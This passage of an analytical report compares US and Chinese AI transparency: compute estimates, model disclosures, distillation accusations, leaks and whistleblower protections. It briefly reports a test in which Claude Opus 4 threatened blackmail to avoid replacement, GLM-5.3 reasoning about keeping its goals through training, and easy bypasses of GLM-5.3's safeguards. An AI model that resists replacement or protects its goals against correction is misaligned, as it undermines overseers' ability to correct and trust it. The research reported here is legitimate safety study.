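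The match does not confirm the outside estimates, because it depends on the assumed precision and nobody outside China knows exactly what the ministry counted. According to China AI Dispatch, the ministry's figure covers all AI computing registered with the authorities, including smart-city systems. If the ministry used 8-bit operations, its figure would be close to Epoch AI's one million for chips that Chinese companies bought through official channels. The ministry's figure could therefore either include smuggled chips or leave them out.

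China AI Dispatch reported that the ministry's number was 6,000 times higher than the Top500 total and that China's capacity exceeded Western estimates "by several orders of magnitude". The same article gives the Top500 total as about 300 exaflops and calls the ministry's figure "more than six times higher", which is correct, since 1,882 divided by 300 is about 6.3. The 6,000 figure would be right only if the total were about 300 petaflops, a thousand times smaller, so somebody probably confused petaflops with exaflops.

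Even the ratio of six compares unlike quantities. The Top500 ranks individual supercomputers that their owners choose to enter, by measured performance on a test that uses 64-bit operations. An H100's rated speed at 64 bits is about one-fifteenth of its speed at 16 bits. The ministry was apparently adding up a whole country's capacity, including many machines that nobody would enter in the ranking. Most American AI data centers are missing from the Top500 too. Converted to H100e, the ministry's number is lower than ChinaTalk's median for all the compute China can use.

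### Whose accounts the chips appear in

The uncertainty in the published estimates depends a lot on who sold the chips. The top of ChinaTalk's range for China's legal purchases from foreign companies is about 1.4 times the bottom, and the ratio for Google's own TPUs is nearly the same. The ratio is about 1.8 for OpenAI's compute, 2 for Chinese-made chips, 3 for chips that Chinese companies rent abroad and 5.5 for Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips.

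Nvidia and AMD have to report their revenue to American investors whoever the customer is, and for several years they sold chips designed specifically for China. Outsiders therefore know about as much about China's legal chip imports as about a large American company's chips.

The uncertainty about American compute is smaller than the uncertainty about China's as a percentage but larger in absolute terms. American companies had about 14 million H100e at the end of 2025. A 10 percent error in that figure would be 1.4 million H100e, which is most of what China had within its borders. An agreement limiting the ratio between the two countries' compute would therefore require a good count of both.

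Data centers in other countries can also be traced through tender documents, property deals and imported servers, which ChinaTalk used to estimate the Chinese projects in Southeast Asia. It is harder to find out who uses them. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their computing served Chinese firms, and none would say. Part of China's compute therefore stays hidden because American companies keep customer information confidential.

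The US government moved to restrict this rented computing in November 2026. The stated aim was to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around limits on chip exports (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). Advanced chips now need a license if they go into a data center that provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that the rule requires licenses for shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. American-owned operations there can be exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. The US government will learn more about who uses these chips from the licenses and reports, which the public may never see.

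The rule gives Chinese companies another reason to use domestic chips, which are harder to count. A Huawei chip that goes from a Chinese factory to a Chinese data center crosses no border and appears in no American company's accounts. TechNode (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's new Ascend 950DT chips at a site in Inner Mongolia. The report relied on unnamed sources, and the schedule depended on how many chips Huawei could make. Nvidia would eventually have to include a comparable order in its reported revenue.

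Chinese chip production still leaves traces abroad because it has relied on foreign suppliers. When engineers took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B, they found silicon matching chips that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made for another Chinese firm. Blablová and Rahman cite an estimate that TSMC shipped more than 2 million such pieces to Huawei's shell companies despite export controls. As China replaces foreign suppliers, this kind of evidence will become scarcer. An analyst who knew how many chips a Chinese factory had started making would still have to estimate how many worked. Reported yields at SMIC, which makes most of Huawei's chips, were below 50 percent in 2025, compared with about 90 percent at TSMC.

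Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it lacks high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as it could get at home in 2028, Epoch AI calculates that it would still produce only about 11 percent as much compute as Nvidia. But by early 2026 Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the main source of new AI compute in China, so errors in estimating its production affect the Chinese total much more than the world total.

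The uncertainty grows quickly in forecasts. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms. It projects that if Washington strictly enforces its controls, the American total in 2030 could be 5 to 17 times the Chinese total, depending mostly on how fast China expands its own chip production.

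### What stays hidden in the United States

American disclosures reveal much more about how many chips companies buy than about what the chips are used for. Google uses its chips for AI research, search, advertising and cloud customers, and Epoch AI does not know how the company divides them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their computing, so most of the chips they use appear under other companies' names. Power permits and satellite images can reveal the size of a building but not whose model is running inside.

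Classified work is the largest deliberate gap in the public data. Amazon and Microsoft run separate cloud data centers for secret government work, and the public does not know how many AI chips these contain. Epoch AI puts the US national laboratories, some of which do classified nuclear weapons research, in its "Other" category with dozens of smaller companies.

Commercial chips that the government uses for secret work are still part of the makers' reported sales, so an estimate of the national total should include them. The estimate would be too low only if an agency used specially made chips that no company reported selling. A Chinese analyst could therefore estimate fairly well how many AI chips the United States has without knowing how many the National Security Agency uses.

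## What American and Chinese developers disclose about their AI models

For individual AI models, the usual picture of an open America and a closed China is partly reversed. In the spring of 2026, anyone in the United States could download and run leading Chinese models, while Anthropic had given its new model, Mythos, only to selected organizations. Lohn (2026) told a congressional commission that April, in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, that China would have to steal Mythos to find out what it could do.

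Training an AI model produces billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it responds. If a company publishes the weights, anyone can run and test the model on their own computers, and the model is called open-weight. A company that keeps the weights secret sells access to the model over the internet instead, so it can watch how customers use the model and cut them off.

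| Information | Leading American companies | Chinese companies that publish weights |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and number of parameters | Secret for their best models | Public |
| Training data | General description | General description, sometimes with the amount |
| Computing used in training | Mostly secret | Varies, but outsiders can often estimate it |
| Safety tests | Long published reports | Little |
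| Unreleased models | A few charts in late 2026 | Almost nothing |

### What American companies publish

The leading American companies usually release a new model with a system card, a long report on the tests they ran and the problems they found. Some findings are embarrassing. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4, in a test set in a fictional office, often threatened to expose an engineer's affair to avoid being replaced.

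Many companies also publish safety frameworks. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, developers use these to identify in advance the abilities that would pose an intolerable risk without enough safeguards. One example is helping people with basic technical training make a biological weapon.

In 2025, a California law, SB 53, made some of this disclosure compulsory. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and a report on each new frontier model they release, though they can redact trade secrets and security details. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days, but the public has no right to see the incident reports. Lohn thought SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act made only "generic demands for incident reporting and abstract cyber defenses".

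SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less, including some that set new performance records. The law's reporting duties may therefore not have applied to them, although Anthropic publishes system cards anyway. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that relying on this threshold had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, outside the rules. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reported that Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June 2026 and expects it to affect its own models more than most competitors'.

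Companies that want to sell shares have to disclose more. Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing in October 2026 broke down its $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of the year. Most of it went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers, according to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Outsiders could not have learned this breakdown from chip sales or satellite images.

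Developers rarely say anything about models they have not released. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a chart of how well the company's models predicted text after the first stage of training, and it included one unreleased model. Anthropic replied on 4 December with a chart of three of its own unreleased models, from August, September and November. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) notes that the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. The charts show that these models exist and roughly how they compare with each company's earlier ones. But OpenAI and Anthropic measured prediction on different data, so the charts don't show which company is ahead.

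Anthropic has also started publishing figures on how much of its research AI does, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes plans to let evaluators from several outside organizations work inside the company, with about the same access as its own risk staff. The evaluators could then check such figures, which readers now have to take on trust.

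### What Chinese companies publish

Zhipu, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Meituan have all published the weights of major models, usually with a technical paper. In its December 2024 paper on V3, DeepSeek reported that the model's final training took 2.788 million GPU hours on Nvidia H800 chips. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, hardware and training computation from its 2023 report on the model, citing competition and safety.

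Lohn attributes the difference to the companies' goals. American companies want the most capable model whatever it costs, while Chinese companies want the most users and offer free models that are good enough for many purposes. The Chinese companies' openness is therefore a business strategy that they can drop. Some never adopted it fully. In 2025, Alibaba published many models but did not release the weights of its largest, Qwen3-Max.

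Chinese companies have been more selective about what they disclose on hardware, especially Chinese-made hardware. In June 2026 the delivery company Meituan disclosed that it had trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 domestic chips, but did not name them. In *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, an analysis for the newsletter Tech Buzz China, Cunningham (2026) inferred the likely type from a remark that each chip had less memory than an H800, which has 80 gigabytes. That ruled out Huawei's newer chips and pointed to its older 64-gigabyte 910B or a similar chip. Meituan also did not disclose how long the training took or how often the chips failed, so outsiders cannot judge the cluster's efficiency.

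Chinese law requires disclosure mainly to the state. A company offering a chatbot to the public must assess its security and register it with the internet regulator, which publishes the names of approved services but not their test results. The testing rules are public. A 2024 document from the national cybersecurity standards committee calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and for acceptable answers to at least 90 percent of a sample. The first risk on its list is content that violates "core socialist values". Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, argues that ideological control is central to what Beijing means by AI safety. Passing these tests is weak evidence about whether a model could evade human control or help someone build a weapon.

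Chinese companies publish much less than the leading American ones about tests for those dangers, but the divide is not purely national. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, ranked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind well ahead of the rest, partly because they disclosed more. The lower-ranked companies included the American companies xAI and Meta as well as the Chinese companies Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

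Ties to the Chinese state are also hard to trace. Zhipu listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, so anyone can read its accounts and see its main shareholders. But accounts seldom describe work for the military. The US Commerce Department restricted exports to Zhipu in January 2025, alleging that its research helped modernize the Chinese military. Zhipu said the decision had no factual basis, and outsiders cannot settle the dispute by examining the model weights it has published.

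### Estimating the computing behind a model

Public estimates of the computing used to train Claude models have typically been too high, according to Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer. Outsiders can get better estimates for many Chinese models, because they can use a standard approximation:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters active at a time × words or word fragments in the training data

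LongCat has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses an average of only 48 billion at a time, and Meituan reported training it on about 35 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is therefore 6 × (48 × 10^9) × (35 × 10^12), or about 1.0 × 10^25 operations. An analyst who knew only the total number of parameters would have overestimated it by a factor of 33. Moonshot's Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters at a time, but Moonshot did not disclose the amount of training data, so Cunningham borrowed LongCat's figure and arrived at about 2.4 × 10^25 operations.

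These numbers are rough and cover only the final run of the first training stage. Cunningham thinks that run may account for a fifth or less of all the computing a developer needs to produce such a model. But for Claude, outsiders know neither the number of active parameters nor the amount of data, so they have to estimate computing from spending or from the model's quality. The second method fails when better algorithms improve models without more computing, and McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to such improvements.

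During the missile gap scare, Soviet secrecy led American analysts to overestimate how many missiles the Soviet Union had. Similarly, secrecy at the American company Anthropic would have led a Chinese planner using public estimates to overestimate how much computing a leading model requires. Anthropic has only partly corrected the error, because it gave an upper limit for most of its 2026 models but no figure for any individual model.

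### What outsiders found in GLM-5.3

Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in August 2026. In October, researchers at Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, reported that the reasoning the model writes out before acting sometimes included the idea that its output might become training material, so that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) calls this "update-aware reasoning". The researchers had not tried to provoke it and found it unexpectedly in standard tests that mentioned neither training nor future models.

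This kind of reasoning is worrying because a model with bad goals would have to reason this way to behave well during training, keep those goals and act on them after release. In Apollo's examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to believe it was protecting goals its developers wanted.

American companies usually show customers only a summary of a model's reasoning, and Apollo has needed their cooperation to read more. Apollo could study GLM-5.3 without Zhipu's permission, as could the security firm Irregular and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which assessed the model's hacking ability in September. GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

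Anthropic also tested Zhipu's GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has reason to present open release as dangerous, but anyone who doubts the result can download the model and repeat the test. Zhipu cannot download Anthropic's Mythos to test it in the same way.

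Publishing a model's weights is an unusual form of disclosure because it gives away the product. The Soviet Union could declare a missile without handing it over, but a rival that downloads GLM-5.3 to inspect it can also use it.

A model's weights don't show how its behavior developed during training. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that update-aware reasoning grew out of reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. According to Zhipu, as reported in 钛媒体's *实测GLM-5.3*, GLM-5.3 has the same base as the previous version and all its gains came from this later training. Testing Højmark and Newman's guess would require Zhipu's internal records and intermediate versions of the model. They argue that this is why evaluators should study such behavior throughout training.

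The weights also don't show what else a company has built or who is using the published model. A police department or an army can run a copy on its own computers without the developer or anyone else knowing. An American company that sells access online can at least look for misuse in its own records, but outsiders learn only what it chooses to report.

### Leaks and government demands

Around the end of March 2026, source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, leaked onto the internet. Lohn told the commission that Chinese readers would have noticed a routine in it for sabotaging models meant to copy Anthropic's product. Such a routine is much less useful once the people it targets have read the code. All three leading American developers have accused Chinese companies of training models on the output of American ones.

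The main Chinese leak that year came from investors. In July, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who rarely gives interviews, answered questions for about four hours during the company's first fundraising from institutions, and a transcript soon spread online. According to Cunningham, Liang said DeepSeek had been allocated roughly 16,000 Huawei chips, equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's current generation. Cunningham considered the ratio reasonable for running finished models, but estimated that training a leading model would take eight to ten Huawei chips for each Nvidia one.

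The transcript also helped clarify which stages of the V4 model's training had used Huawei chips. DeepSeek and Huawei had not specified this in April, when they announced that the model worked on those chips. A fleet of 16,000 chips could plausibly serve DeepSeek's customers and do much of the later training, but its size does not prove that the initial training took place on Chinese hardware. DeepSeek reportedly paused its next round of fundraising after the leak. Anthropic also gave investors information about its computing, but it did so in a public share filing, which securities law penalizes it for falsifying.

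American companies also have to answer to regulators. On 14 October 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands, each more than 50 pages long, for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Sends Civil Investigative Demands to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) takes these details from an Axios report based on an unnamed source. On 26 October, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). The agency keeps such material confidential while it investigates, but a lawsuit could make some of it public.

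Chinese authorities can be at least as demanding. According to Wang, they barred Manus's executives from leaving the country while investigating Meta's purchase of the Chinese AI company. The government then blocked the deal. Both governments can therefore obtain information that a company keeps secret, but American companies can challenge a demand in independent courts, where the dispute becomes public.

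### Washington's unpublished testing rules

The US government has been secretive about its own role in checking models. In August 2026 the White House completed a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models before release. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reports that the White House described the framework only in general terms and did not say which companies took part. Allen's organization, the nonprofit Protect Democracy, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act on 1 September.

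The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration still declined to produce the key documents. On 30 October the government said that all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, were exempt, citing national security, confidential business information and the privacy of presidential and legal advice, among other grounds. It did have to list what it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the list, which includes the seven-page framework, dated 31 July, and 28 messages telling AI companies which partners could use a model before release.

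China was more open on this point, since anyone can read its rules for testing chatbots. The American advantage was that a private group could sue the White House and publish the reply.

### The risks of speaking out

In 2024, departing OpenAI employees learned that they could lose shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticize the company. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused, although he expected to lose most of his family's wealth. After journalists published the terms, OpenAI dropped them and released former employees from the promise. That June, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for a right to warn the public about risks.

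SB 53 later gave them part of what they wanted by barring developers from punishing employees who report a substantial danger of catastrophe to the state attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers. But it covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks, and it does not protect disclosures to newspapers. Federal law shields people who report securities fraud, and lets anyone give an official a trade secret in confidence to report a suspected crime. An engineer who goes to the press instead may be fired and sued, and may go to prison if the information is classified.

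China also encourages some insiders to report violations. In 2019 its cabinet told regulators to reward and protect employees who report serious violations, and its cybersecurity law requires officials to keep the identities of people who report to them confidential. These protections cover reports to the state, so they are of little use to someone who wants to complain about the state or inform the public. Giving state secrets or intelligence to a foreign organization can bring a life sentence, and officials have wide discretion over what counts as either.

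Even public criticism carries risks. When Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, warned that a national cyber identity system would expand state control, the authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account, according to Wang. Wuhan police reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang in January 2020 for warning colleagues about a new virus. The government cleared his name only after he died from the virus.

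The laws of both countries thus favor people who report to officials. The countries differ most in the risks of going beyond officials, since an American who does so usually risks a career, while a Chinese citizen may risk prison. A treaty that relied on insiders to expose cheating would probably get more reports from Americans.

Chinese employees sometimes speak out. In July 2025 an anonymous group compared the published weights of a Huawei model and an Alibaba model and claimed that Huawei had copied Alibaba's. Huawei denied this. A person claiming to work in the Huawei laboratory that built the model then anonymously posted a long account on GitHub, an American website, alleging that colleagues under pressure to show results had repackaged other companies' models.

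## China's collection of open research and AI technology

China has a national network of people whose job is to read foreign science, which helps its engineers learn from American work even though they cannot download the leading American models. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) traces the network's statutes to 1958 and credits it with supporting China's nuclear weapons program. The network employs about 100,000 collectors, analysts and field operatives, roughly as many people as an American panel thought were handling open foreign material for the Soviet Union in 1982.

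The Chinese word *qingbao* means both "information" and "intelligence". According to CSET, Chinese officials turn to open sources first, while American agencies mainly use them to support secret reporting.

### From a directive to a report

Two institutes acquire foreign documents for the whole country. The Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China serves civilian users, and the China Defense Science and Technology Information Center serves the military. Smaller groups work inside ministries, local governments, factories and laboratories.

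In 1991 two of the system's builders, Huo Zhongwen and Wang Zongxiao, published a manual on collecting military technology. They estimated that open sources could meet at least 80 percent of users' needs and wanted collectors to study those needs before choosing what to acquire. Analysts then sort the material and write it up for the institute or factory that wanted it. CSET found that the staff still pay close attention to their "customers" and measure their own results.

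*China's Access to Foreign AI Technology* (Hannas and Chang, 2019) describes how the State Council, China's cabinet, sets broad priorities in a directive, which leads to ministry policies and then to recruitment notices, conferences and meetings of Chinese professional associations abroad. The later documents typically cite the original directive. But Hannas, a former CIA officer, and Chang could not normally trace an order for a particular technology to the office that wanted it. Vetrov's documents showed Western governments which Soviet offices had wanted particular technologies.

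### Recruits and purchases

Hannas and Chang judged in 2019 that China was acquiring AI technology mainly by legal means, including joint research, conferences, patents and investment. However, many of these transfers, possibly most, went unmonitored and unknown outside China. The 2017 national AI plan encouraged Chinese companies to buy foreign firms, invest in start-ups and open research centers abroad.

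China's recruitment programs bring in people as well as documents. Project 111, which began in 2006, sought 1,000 experts from the world's top 100 universities and research institutes, according to ITIF (2025), a technology policy institute in Washington. The better-known Thousand Talents Plan followed in 2008, and hundreds of similar programs now exist. Some let scientists keep their jobs abroad while sending information to China.

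The number of Chinese students and researchers in the United States rose from about 68,000 in the 2006–07 school year to about 370,000 in January 2020, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (2020), which advises Congress. These figures include everyone who came to study or do research, so they are a poor measure of how many were collecting technology for China.

Recruits matter because they bring know-how that is hard to get from a document. Lohn told the commission in April 2026 that this advantage may be shrinking because companies are recording their procedures and experience for AI agents to use, and a hacker can copy those files. At the same hearing, Lin, who runs a technology company, described a systematic, state-directed effort that had grown from conventional cyber espionage into mass data acquisition (*Taking a Bigger Byte*, 2026). Hannas and Chang,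 by contrast, had found that parts of the system were highly systematic but much of it was disorganized and duplicative.

### Training on another model's answers

AI has added another way to acquire technology, called distillation. A developer sends a strong model many questions, records the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. That model can gain some of the stronger model's skills without the developer having to repeat all the work that produced them.

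Distillation is common and often uncontroversial. In January 2025, DeepSeek published smaller models it had made by training Alibaba and Meta models on about 800,000 examples, mostly generated by its own R1 model. American companies object when competitors train on their models' outputs without permission. Anthropic and OpenAI do not offer their services in China, and their terms forbid customers from using outputs to build competing models.

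| Date | Accuser | Accused | Claimed scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Anthropic | DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax | More than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | Alibaba | 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts |
| September 2026 | NSA, FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA | DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun, Zhipu | Billions of tokens since 2024 |

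TechInformed reported the February figures. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of the exchanges and DeepSeek for only about 150,000, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Exposes Chinese AI Labs' Claude Distillation Attacks with 16M+ Exchanges*. Miller (2026) reported in *Anthropic Identifies Illicit Campaigns Targeting Its AI Models* that Anthropic said it had connected the accounts to the three companies through internet addresses, metadata and signs of shared infrastructure.

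The three agencies wrote in their advisory of 8 September that distillation formed "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' development strategy, according to CyberScoop. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) adds that the agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation.

Anthropic published more cases that month. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a short summary of another outlet's report, puts one Alibaba operation at 151 million exchanges. It also describes companies secretly passing their own customers' requests to Claude and buying transcripts from resellers. Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026) reports that on 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation.

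### What the accusations leave open

China's Commerce Ministry called the American allegations groundless. It said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026, in the state-run Global Times). In July Beijing had accused American companies of training models on Chinese examples (AFP, *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples*, 2026). Some critics also called Anthropic's complaint hypocritical. The company had agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading pirated books to train its models (Fortune, 2026).

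InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), citing Gizmodo, reported that China's internet regulator was investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed users' requests to Claude. Such an investigation would suggest that Beijing took at least part of the American account seriously, although it may have been concerned about Chinese users' data leaving the country.

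Outsiders cannot easily check who controlled the accounts. The June figures average about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy programmer could reach. Showing that thousands of accounts belonged to one operation requires logs that only Anthropic and its partners can see.

*America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a gray market that sells access to Claude in China for as much as 70 to 90 percent below the official price. Its customers include professors, students and programmers as well as AI companies. The resellers register accounts in bulk, disguise where requests come from and sometimes sell records of customers' conversations to model developers. A Chinese company could therefore train on Claude's answers without opening false accounts itself. This description relies heavily on a ChinaTalk investigation, which was based mostly on interviews and circumstantial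 evidence, according to *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*.

It is also unclear how much distillation has helped. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that Anthropic's figures do not measure distillation's role across the Chinese industry. When American officials accused Moonshot of copying to build Kimi K3, several researchers said the evidence was lacking, and some pointed to the model's technical innovations (Shen, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, 2026). DeepSeek's work with 800,000 examples shows that 13 million exchanges could make a real difference to a model. To find out whether they did, someone would have to train the same model with and without them.

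Lohn told the commission that it was unclear whether American laws on hacking, copyright or economic espionage prohibited distillation. If the accusations are true, the companies probably broke Anthropic's terms of service, which is a less serious charge than theft.

### What China keeps from leaving

While China collects information abroad, it has been making its own harder to obtain. Restrictions on academic papers and company records began to affect foreign subscribers in 2023, amid new rules on data. Since September 2022, companies have needed to pass a government security assessment before sending abroad any data that officials consider important, though Beijing relaxed some of the requirements in 2024. A revised anti-espionage law, in effect since July 2023, covers not only state secrets but also documents and data "related to national security and interests". The law does not define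 that phrase, so a Chinese consultant can hardly know in advance which company records are safe to give a foreign client.

In October 2026 China proposed adding 40 technologies to its export control list, 23 of them in AI. The proposal would ban exports of core technologies for large models trained on sensitive national data and could restrict models with 2 trillion parameters or more (Chan, 2026, *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*). Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max exceed that size, while Meituan's LongCat 2.0, with 1.6 trillion, does not. Foreign customers could still use a restricted model over the internet (AsiaOne, 2026, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*).

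The proposal would not necessarily end the publication of large models' weights, because Beijing could still license the export of restricted technologies. If publication did end, China's strongest models would become about as closed as America's. Foreigners would keep the copies they already had but could test newer models only through the developer's own service.

Travel rules that took effect on 15 September let the government bar citizens from leaving if they violate technology export regulations or endanger the country's "industrial or technological security". Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, said in AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) that only actual cases would show outsiders how widely Beijing applied the rules. InternetUA, relaying a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources, says that leading AI specialists at companies such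 as Alibaba and DeepSeek have faced travel limits since early 2026. The spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now need approval too, even for short trips. Bloomberg suggested that ambitious researchers might respond by leaving China earlier in their careers.

### How much flows the other way

Americans still get a lot of AI technology and research from China. *Two Loops* (2026), by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, reports that developers had made more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models by March. Lohn noted that even major American companies use Chinese models because they can run them on their own servers without sending sensitive data to OpenAI or Anthropic. Chinese scientists also publish much of their best work in English.

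American companies can even learn about Chinese research from people who evade their bans. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a review of 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversary states. The review found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Researchers had disclosed their plans and unpublished results to Claude while asking for help, in one case while trying to hide which toxin they were studying. Anthropic did not name the countries, but the cases show that foreign scientists who use an American model may reveal unpublished work.

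The countries differ more in how hard they try to use each other's publications. Chinese pupils learn English at school, whereas few American engineers read Chinese. Machine translation has reduced this obstacle, but analysts still need to know which papers matter, and translation doesn't give them access to closed databases. In 2023 Hannas told Congress that American efforts to monitor foreign science were "frankly pathetic", according to The Washington Times (2023).

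The US government has also restricted access to some of its own work on China. *China, Open-Source Information, and Transparency* (Cheng, 2020) reports that the government once shared translations of foreign media widely, but that by 2020 people could read its open-source collection only on government-approved computers. University researchers therefore lost a source on China. A larger open-source program would correct part of the imbalance without restricting American papers, and CSET has proposed a national center for this purpose.

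### Whether to restrict American openness

Advocates of tighter limits worry most about research that also serves the Chinese military or police. *Eyes Wide Open* (Stoff and Tiffert 2021) examines the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a leading AI center. Parts of the institute do beneficial research in fields such as medicine, but it also works with public security agencies. A foreign scientist who collaborates on a harmless project there may be strengthening an institution that does both. Strider's *From Innovation to Weaponization* (2025) makes a similar case about American research with institutes linked to the Chinese military, though Strider sells intelligence on such risks.

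Hannas and Chang offer another argument for restriction, although they do not recommend closing American research. They think Americans overrate their creative advantage, and they call the belief that the United States can always out-innovate China "probably untenable". The Corson panel had counted on American science staying ahead of Soviet science. China's industry is much stronger than the Soviet Union's was, and Lohn estimates that Chinese AI models have tended to trail the leading American ones by only about half a year.

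But a stronger China makes restrictions less effective, because Chinese researchers can reproduce more of what Americans withhold. The United States would also lose more from restrictions when it has more to learn from Chinese colleagues. Lohn wanted more visas for scientists and students, saying that American policies had already driven away foreign talent and helped Chinese recruiters. An article by Emily Weinstein and Ainikki Riikonen, listed in CSET's 2021 commentary, called the China Initiative, a Justice Department campaign against economic espionage, counterproductive to American innovation. *Testimony of John C. Yang* (2026) urged Congress to pursue real threats with precise, evidence-based enforcement and not to treat Asian Americans as agents of a foreign government.

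Nobody has measured the gains and losses from broad limits on university research well enough to settle whether they are justified, but the case against them looks stronger. Losing foreign scientists and collaborators would hurt the United States immediately, while China could replace much of what it lost. Limits on publication also would not prevent distillation, which depends on access to models that companies sell.

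Protecting unpublished model weights and training methods is easier to justify. Lohn recommended specific federal security rules for large AI developers and wanted Congress to make these companies prove they can protect their technology before giving them further support. Such rules would make hacking harder but would not stop a customer from recording a model's answers. In June 2026, the US government briefly placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Uren thinks the controls probably prevented Chinese distillation of the models, but only by effectively keeping everyone from using them.

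## Whether checks on a US-China AI agreement would favor the closed side

Washington can impose export controls on its own. It has also talked with Beijing about the dangers of AI, first at an official meeting in Geneva in May 2024 and again in 2026, when Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed them at three meetings. The 2026 talks are not known to have covered verification.

The new talks grew out of the Beijing summit in May. China announced a government dialogue on AI as a formal outcome, while Washington initially issued no matching statement, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. In September, during Xi's state visit to Washington, both governments confirmed the dialogue and agreed to open a channel for AI incidents. The White House did not define what counts as an incident (Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue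 and incident channel*). Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, wrote that such dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

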